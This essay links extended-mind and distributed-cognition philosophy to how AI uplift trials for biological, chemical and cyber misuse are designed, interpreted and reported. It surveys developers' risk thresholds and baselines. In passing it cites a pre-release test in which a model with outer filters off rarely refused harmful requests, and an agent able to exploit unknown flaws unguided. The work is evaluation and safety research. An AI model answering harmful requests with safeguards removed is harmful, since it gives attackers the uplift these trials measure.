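Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

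Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. Looking something up once in a guidebook would be a much weaker case, and they thought the internet would usually fail several of the conditions.

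A chatbot on a phone comes closer to being part of a person's thinking than the internet of 1998 did, at least for someone who consults it constantly and believes what it says. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold call AI tools that people use as part of their own thinking "AI extenders", to distinguish them from systems that act independently.

Clark and Chalmers also point out that a person's competence drops if they lose the outside component, just as it would if they lost part of their brain. An uplift trial measures this kind of drop, but it cannot show that the model was part of the user's mind. A runner also slows down without shoes, even though the shoes are not part of the runner.

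### Connected to a mind or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue against Clark that a close connection between two things does not make one a part of the other. Being coupled to a mathematician does not make a pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4, just as a nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They propose that a process is cognitive only if it involves states that have meaning in themselves, unlike written words, which get their meaning from convention. They argue that, on the available evidence, only processes in the brain qualify.

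In his published reply, Clark points out that a single brain cell does not think either, yet it is part of something that does. The question is therefore whether a larger thinking system has incorporated the notebook or merely uses it, not whether the notebook itself thinks. The conditions of trust and access are meant to distinguish these two cases. This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil, but the conditions may not distinguish the cases correctly.

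Adams and Aizawa supported their view partly by listing things that brains could do and consumer electronics could not, such as processing language and recognizing faces. AI systems now do both, so that evidence is out of date. Adams and Aizawa could still argue that models process information differently from brains, or that a model's internal states have no meaning of their own, a claim philosophers still dispute.

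Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that thinking may depend heavily on outside tools but denies that this makes the tools part of the mind. Similarly, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but the economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if this "embedded" view explains the evidence as well as the extended-mind view does, we should prefer it because it requires a smaller change to existing ideas.

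He also argues that Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions are too easy to meet. Anyone with a phone could call directory assistance at any time and would trust the answer. By those conditions, that person already believes every listed number, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this result, since the person has never accepted most of the numbers. But that condition gives a special role to the person's own consciousness, and Clark and Chalmers had wanted to show that the boundary between the person and the world was not special.

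The objection is even stronger for AI. Someone who trusted a chatbot completely would already "believe" every answer it could give, including a dangerous fact they had never thought to ask about. That would be useless for judging risk, because what people get from a model depends greatly on what they think to tell or ask it, as the Oxford medical trial showed. Under the fourth condition, only answers the person has already received and accepted could count as beliefs. The extended mind might then include a user's saved notes, but not the model's first answer to a new question.

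### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies a whole cockpit instead of one person's mind. He is a cognitive scientist and qualified pilot who had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit. As an airliner slows to land, its crew must extend panels on the wings at the right moments, because each wing setting has a minimum safe speed. These speeds vary with the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to work them out for every landing.

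On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, one pilot reads the weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the minimum speed is 227 knots with the wing panels retracted, and the landing speed is 128 knots with the rear panels fully extended. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial. They do this about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time. Later, when the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying the aircraft calls for the next wing setting and the other moves the lever. The pilots also check the markers against the card and each other's dials.

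Hutchins argues that the markers replace the task of remembering a number with the easier one of seeing whether a needle has reached a marker, without improving either pilot's memory. In his account, the cockpit remembers the speeds through its pilots, instruments and procedures together. For example, if a pilot sets a marker wrongly once in 100 landings and the cross-check catches nine in ten of those errors, a wrong setting survives once in 1,000 landings. That rate describes the cockpit as a whole, not either pilot's memory.

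Pilots had also found a use for the equipment that its designers did not plan. One marker has a base about ten knots wide, so pilots can see at a glance whether they are within five knots of the target speed. Testing only the dial or only a pilot's memory would not reveal this use.

### Brief or distrustful use

Hutchins's approach is called distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts it with the extended mind in a discussion of students who use AI. Extended-mind theorists ask when a tool belongs to one person's mind, while researchers of distributed cognition ask how the work is spread across people, objects and established practices.

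Distributed cognition suits most AI use better than Clark and Chalmers's extended mind does, because it requires neither a long relationship nor trust. A researcher can study the system that carries out a task even if that system lasts only half an hour. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a model becomes less a part of a user's mind the more carefully the user checks it, so a gullible user would have a more extended mind than a careful one. In the cockpit, checking is part of how the system remembers. Most people with models in the Scale AI and SecureBio study tried to verify the answers, so they would not have met the condition of automatic trust.

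The Tetris argument is less demanding than the Otto argument because it concerns a process rather than a lasting belief, so it could cover a short exchange with a chatbot. Rupert worries that this kind of reasoning could lead us to count an enormous number of systems, many lasting only moments.

Researchers who study distributed cognition also have to decide where a system ends, because the crew depends on air traffic controllers and on whoever printed the speed cards. Rupert leaves Hutchins's group cases aside because it is unclear whether groups have mental states. But a researcher can trace how information moves through a cockpit, or through a conversation with a chatbot, without settling that question. Calling a person and a chatbot one system also doesn't mean that they work well together. Pilots have standardized training and compulsory checks, which most chatbot users lack.

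### Intelligence that belongs to an agent and its surroundings

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, apply similar ideas to AI. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. In their version of Otto's story, he can find a museum in Manhattan without a notebook, though slowly, because the streets form a regular grid. A man with the same illness who loses his phone in the woods cannot find his way at all.

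The difficulty is deciding which surroundings to include. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle solve this by counting only what a person needs for a particular type of task. This excludes the oxygen people breathe, because they need it for every task.

The rule works well for a speed card, but applied strictly it would exclude a chatbot that someone uses for biology, programming and letters, simply because it has so many uses. Barack and Jaegle acknowledge that their conditions may not settle every case, and general-purpose AI seems to be one of the difficult cases.

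### A copied answer, a long collaboration and an absent user

A novice who asks a chatbot one question and copies the answer is using it like a guidebook consulted once, so the model does not become part of the novice's mind. Rupert argues that a person who creates a huge database with one keystroke would at least have to grasp what it says before we could call its contents their beliefs. Much the same is true of a novice who copies a procedure without understanding it.

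The embedded view is right that the novice used a tool, but it leaves out how little of the thinking the novice did. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI may make students less mentally active by doing the work for them. Distributed cognition describes the division of labor best, because a researcher tracing the information would see that the novice supplied the question, the model supplied the plan, and the novice carried it out.

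An expert who corrects a model over several weeks uses it constantly and has easy access to it, but does not trust it automatically the way Otto trusts his notebook. Only a file of results the expert has already checked would resemble the notebook. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for work with generative AI that falls between a person's own intended creation and an extended process. The term fits this collaboration because the expert directs the work but does not originate all of it.

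Suppose that the model gives a right answer 60% of the time and the expert keeps 95% of those answers. When the model is wrong, the expert finds the right answer half of the time, which is also how often the expert would succeed alone. Together they succeed

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%

of the time. Rupert could describe this as a skilled person using a tool, and Hutchins as a system with a check built in. The success rate is 77% either way.

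In the last case, a person starts an autonomous agent and leaves. Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on two-way interaction between the person and the tool, which is missing here. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes the reverse arrangement, in which people extend a machine's thinking. That might describe an agent that asks people for help when it gets stuck, but not one whose user has left.

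Barack and Jaegle imagine someone similar, a worker in the year 3000 called George who presses buttons in an automated tool factory. George produces far better tools than a prehistoric master craftsman, but the factory keeps running, though less efficiently, when he stops paying attention. He is not essential to making the tools, unlike the battery in their other example, which the bulb needs to stay lit.

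A user who has left an agent running is even less involved than George, so the agent is the performer. But the uplift still depends on what the user could have done alone. Uplift can therefore be a relation between a user and a model even when the two do not form one performer.

### Measurement, credit and blame

None of these accounts changes how often people succeed with or without the model, or how often the model succeeds alone. Barack and Jaegle say their claim is about which systems are intelligent, not how to test them. They argue that intelligence cannot be compared in general across different agents and surroundings, but they accept comparisons on a stated measure, such as how often Otto reaches his destination with and without a notebook. An uplift trial makes the same kind of comparison.

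The choice of account can still influence what researchers measure. Someone who thinks like Hutchins will keep the conversations and notebooks as well as the final scores. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial relied on such records. The same researcher would also want to test whole teams, as RAND did, if the people of concern are likely to work in groups.

The idea of the extended mind raises the question of which baseline to use. If a model has become part of how somebody thinks, taking it away for a trial is more like injuring them than returning them to normal. Suppose that the expert above, who succeeded 50% of the time before ever using AI, now succeeds only 40% of the time without it. Liu and colleagues found a loss of this kind in their trials. In the example, the uplift is 27 percentage points over the expert's original success rate, or 37 over their current unaided rate. Researchers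 can report both figures without deciding whether the model is part of the expert's mind.

Credit and blame depend more on whether a person and a model count as one performer, though less than one might expect. Clark and Chalmers wanted to extend "epistemic credit", the credit for working something out, to the tools involved. They also suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Taken literally, this could make banning an attacker's account a kind of injury to the attacker, though few people would consider that a good reason to leave the account open. Rupert notes that Clark sometimes resists extending the self in this way, partly because of concerns about moral responsibility.

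Credit for a plan and blame for using it can also go to different parties. The novice who copied an answer deserves almost no credit for the reasoning but is still to blame for choosing to do harm with it. The person who started the agent and left is also to blame for choosing to do harm. Even in Hutchins's cockpit, where no single person does all the remembering, each pilot has assigned duties and can be held responsible for them. A developer may share the blame if it could have foreseen and prevented the misuse, whether or not its model counts as part of the user's mind.

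## Risk thresholds that name a user, and how to state an uplift finding

AI developers publish thresholds at which they plan to strengthen a model's safeguards. Most thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe the person the model would help, so developers already treat uplift as depending on the user, though they do not all describe the same user.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. The table also covers the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies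 can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Threshold or risk | User | Baseline | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | None given | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | How to test whether a model can replace a top specialist |
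| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | How much help is meaningful |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | None | Existing bottlenecks, undated | Who starts and directs the model |
| Google DeepMind, biology and chemistry | People with low to medium resources | No fixed year | How much training they have |
| EU code | "Malicious actors" | No fixed year | Skill, resources and persistence |

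OpenAI's threshold, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic background in a relevant subject, not a complete beginner. A physics graduate fits Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's. Most of the people who answered the written questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study fit neither, because they had studied subjects such as English and film.

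The well-resourced team Anthropic describes might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to more closely match the danger it had in mind. In March 2025, it had added a threshold for a different user, a state weapons program with moderate resources.

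There is little evidence about this kind of team. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell below the threshold, but MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the human tests behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If nine independent attempts all failed, that would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%.

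Google DeepMind sorts people by resources instead of training. Its description fits a virologist with modest savings but may not fit a very rich beginner. The EU code's wording is even broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the code and a California law, lists the danger of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and of increasing the impact of cyberattacks. Neither phrase specifies whom a company should test, although lower barriers matter most for beginners and greater impact matters most for people who could already attack.

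The cyber thresholds leave out the user almost entirely. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level because, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That describes the agent's own capability rather than any user's uplift, which is reasonable when almost anyone could start the agent.

### One trial, different verdicts

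In a hypothetical trial, people with science degrees try to make a known biological agent, and 12% succeed with help from a new model. Suppose everyone agrees to call help significant if it at least doubles the success rate.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Success with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 12% | 6.0 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 4% | 12% | 3.0 |
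| Everything available today except the new model | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |

If the participants have relevant degrees, the model crosses OpenAI's threshold. Whether it crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on which baseline Anthropic means. The trial did not test a well-resourced team, so it does not support a conclusion about one.

The choice of baseline matters so much because the gain since 2021 has two parts:

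Y(new) − Y(2021) = [Y(new) − Y(today)] + [Y(today) − Y(2021)].

Here the total is 10 percentage points. Earlier tools, including other companies' models, had already added 8 of them, so the new model adds only 2.

A baseline that is updated as models improve can hide a large cumulative change, which one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. If ten models in a row each raise success by a fifth over the last, together they multiply it by about six, yet none comes close to doubling it. With a fixed baseline, once freely available models have raised success to 10%, every later model will cross the threshold, including one that adds nothing. Developers should report both comparisons, since the fixed baseline shows how far the danger has grown and the updated one shows what a new release would add. The 2021 figure will always be partly a guess, because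 people who are denied AI in a study still keep what they have already learned from it.

The thresholds also differ in what counts as success. OpenAI's concerns creating a weapon, while Anthropic's requires help with deploying a weapon as well as with creating or obtaining it. A model that helped people only with creating a weapon could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

A company also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds, though it had not shown that the uplift was large. Under that rule, a wide confidence interval is a reason to strengthen safeguards. The Active Site trial found no increase in the share of novices who completed its core tasks, but could not exclude a doubling. That result would give a company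 no reason to act if it acts only on proven uplift, but would not be sufficient evidence of safety if the company has to rule out a doubling.

### Problems that researchers met in practice

Naming a user and a baseline is easier than finding them. In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies concerned the worst things an attacker might do with a model. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews offer little evidence about trials that companies run privately.

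Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties into nine groups and consider only one entirely new to language models: the model can change during a study without the researchers knowing. One interviewee saw a model refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all the participants with AI at the same time, the comparison with the group without AI is still fair, but it measures a changing product. If participants use different versions at the same time, the result mixes the effects of several models.

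The proposed remedy is for developers to keep a fixed version of the model available throughout a study, and to label both the model and the settings around it. This would make the results easier to interpret, although the public might be using a different system by the time the study ends.

Differences in AI skill are harder to handle. Researchers can measure it during recruitment, divide skilled users evenly between the groups, adjust for it afterwards or train everyone first. Training makes participants more alike but changes the population being studied. Active Site trained everyone, so its result applies to novices with some coaching, not to people opening a chatbot for the first time.

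Control groups can also get hold of AI. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people without the drug probably cannot obtain it. If a share s of the control group secretly uses the model and gains as much from it as everyone else, the measured difference is

(1 − s) × the true difference.

Suppose the success rate is 20% without the model and 40% with it. If a quarter of the control group cheats by using the model, the group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15.

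Researchers have proposed restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to cheating without penalty. Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers could then exclude anyone who does. That is risky, because people who were struggling may be the most likely to cheat, and removing them would make the control group look more able than it was. It would be better to use the admissions to estimate s and divide the measured difference by 1 − s, which gives 15/0.75 = 20 points in the example.

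To deal with changing baselines, interviewees wanted standard comparison conditions for each field and a clear statement of which older technology the AI replaces. They also suggested shared libraries of tasks, because each study can cover only a few of the ways someone might cause harm, and a lack of uplift on one does not rule out uplift on the others. Libraries of misuse tasks would probably have to stay private, since published tasks could end up in a model's training data or give attackers ideas.

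Two other proposals seem less useful for studying misuse. Companies often release products in stages, so researchers can compare people who get access early with people who get it later. This works well for office software, but hardly anyone records how often people attempt serious crimes and fail. Paskov and colleagues also describe using AI agents as participants in pilot studies. Agents could be a cheap way to find a badly written task, but in the Oxford medical trial, simulated users differed too much from real ones to replace them.

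### Standards for reporting results

One interviewee complained that developers' reports often do not reveal whether participants had a day or a week for a task. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, partly addresses this gap by setting out six areas of information that developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological risk, so that others can compare the results and try to reproduce them. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, STREAM covers tests of models alone and explicitly excludes randomized trials with people. A developer could therefore follow it fully and still publish an uplift trial without describing the participants.

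The 33 trial guidelines are meant to fill this gap. Under them, researchers should define the study population by its training in the subject and its skill with AI, and measure both before assigning people to groups. They should also choose in advance which subgroups to compare, test the difference between them directly, and list the settings to which the result should not be generalized.

Some of these demands require larger samples. The guidelines' 0.5% significance threshold for new claims takes about 70% more participants than the usual 5% threshold for the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. According to the guidelines, detecting a difference between subgroups also takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. Four times is too few, by Gelman's arithmetic, if the difference is smaller than the average effect. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines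 produces better studies.

The guidelines also object to the word "uplift" because it presumes that AI improves performance. A researcher who expects improvement may design the study to look for it and pay too little attention to harm. The word also has several meanings. According to the guidelines, RAND has used it for any increase in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI for improvements from one model to the next. Anthropic's September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift as the additional harm someone caused by using AI, and assesses speed, scale and depth. That definition includes actual harm, while Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern what people would be able to do.

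The guidelines suggest replacing "human uplift study" with a description of the study as a randomized trial that estimates an AI system's effect on a human outcome. That description would name the system, the outcome, the population and the alternative used for comparison. Paskov and colleagues agree that "uplift" is a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement, but keep it because policymakers already use it. Keeping it is sensible as long as those four details appear. "Negative uplift" is awkward but clear, and a neutral term such as "treatment effect" would not help a reader who doesn't know which users the researchers tested.

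### A form for stating a finding

The guidelines also provide a template for a study's main claim. The template adds the effect size, its confidence interval, the study period and the limits of the result. According to the guidelines, a claim that does not fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. For misuse, the claim should also specify the model's safeguards, the tools available and what the organizers supplied.

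A recent test shows why an uplift finding should list safeguards on their own line. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of versions of OpenAI's model that had the same weights but different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of harmful requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. A reader could not tell from the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" alone which version someone had tested.

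A complete statement would cover nine items:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, and whether it changed during the study |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were active |
| Users | Their training in the subject and experience with AI |
| Interface and tools | Chat, images, search, agents and any equipment |
| Time | Hours available, and over how many days or weeks |
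| Baseline | What the comparison group could use, including other AI |
| Task | What counted as success, and what the organizers supplied |
| Effect | Both success rates, the difference and its uncertainty |
| Not covered | Groups and settings that the study cannot speak for |

Giving both success rates lets readers calculate a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio for themselves. In this form, the main result of the Active Site trial would read:

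*In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 156 hours over eight weeks on three harmless tasks that stand in for building a virus. Everyone had a supplied laboratory, the internet and four hours of training in using AI. Among those who also had chat access to the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). The result does not cover trained biologists, teams, longer projects, AI agents or later models.*

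The summary "AI does not help novices" turns an uncertain result into a claim of no effect. It also extends a result about three combined tasks to everything a novice might try, although AI probably did help with growing cells. The present tense implies that the result applies to current models, which avoid some of the mistakes that misled the participants.

Few people will repeat a whole paragraph, so researchers should write the short version themselves. For example, they could write "In an eight-week trial, mid-2025 AI models probably raised novices' completion rate by no more than about seven percentage points." This keeps the date, the users and the uncertainty, and is hard to mistake for a finding about experts.

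The form also makes missing information obvious. If it were filled in from the Future of Life Institute's description of Anthropic's planning trials, the line for users would be nearly blank.

### Whether a release decision needs one answer

A company can't decide whether to release a model from a long list of conditional results alone. A single figure would also be easier to compare across models and to write into law. It might be harder to manipulate too, since a company with results for five groups could publicize the most reassuring one.

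This is a good argument for having a clear decision rule, but the rule can use more than one result. In the earlier invented example, a model added 3 percentage points for newcomers, 20 for trained people and 7 for specialists. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards if any group gains more than 10 points. These three results lead to a single decision, which is to add safeguards, because trained people gained more than 10 points. If the company had applied the same threshold to the average for population A, which was mostly newcomers, it would not have added them, because that average was only 4.6 points.

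A company could instead estimate the number of extra successful attacks:

added successes = n(1)·τ(1) + n(2)·τ(2) + … ,

where n is the number of attempts by each group and τ is the group's uplift. With 20 attempts a year by newcomers, five by trained people and one by a specialist, the total is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.07 = 1.67. If trained people make only one attempt, it falls to 0.87. The total depends heavily on guesses about who will try, so the company should publish the group results beside it and let others repeat the sum with their own guesses.

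A table of results by user group would have many gaps at first, and an empty cell should count as unknown rather than zero uplift. Otherwise, a company could pass the test by not recruiting the people most likely to show uplift.

A risk threshold is easier to test if it names a worst plausible user in advance than if it refers to the best of all possible users, because researchers can recruit or imitate a user who has been described, such as Anthropic's well-funded team. However, the most capable user does not always gain the most, so a company should also test at least one less skilled group. A company also has a conflict of interest when it chooses the user for judging its own model. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and those bodies could choose the user too.

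The decision is also less binary than the objection assumes. Anthropic's policy lets trusted users have access without some of its filters, so different people can use the same model with different protections. A company that offers several levels of access needs to know what each group would gain at each level, which it can't learn from a single figure for the model.

Lack of time is a better reason to want a simple answer. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The laboratory work alone in the Active Site trial took eight weeks. So before a release, developers will usually have to rely on tests of the model alone and on trials with older models. They can still state which users those trials covered, and treat any conclusion about the new model drawn from them as a forecast to check later.

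They will also need to repeat the trials as users learn. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it a few years after launch, and thought that studies often confuse the two. A trial with ordinary users measures the first. Adding a group with months of practice would give an early indication of the second, if researchers assign people to that group at random, since people who choose to practice might do better even without it.

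A published result should therefore list the changes that would call for a retest, such as a new interface, a widely shared way of using the model or a much better free alternative. Researchers could start with a quick test, such as rerunning earlier users' questions, and repeat the full trial if the answers have changed enough to matter. Retesting works while the developer can still change the product or restrict access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so what users will learn to do with it has to be estimated before release.
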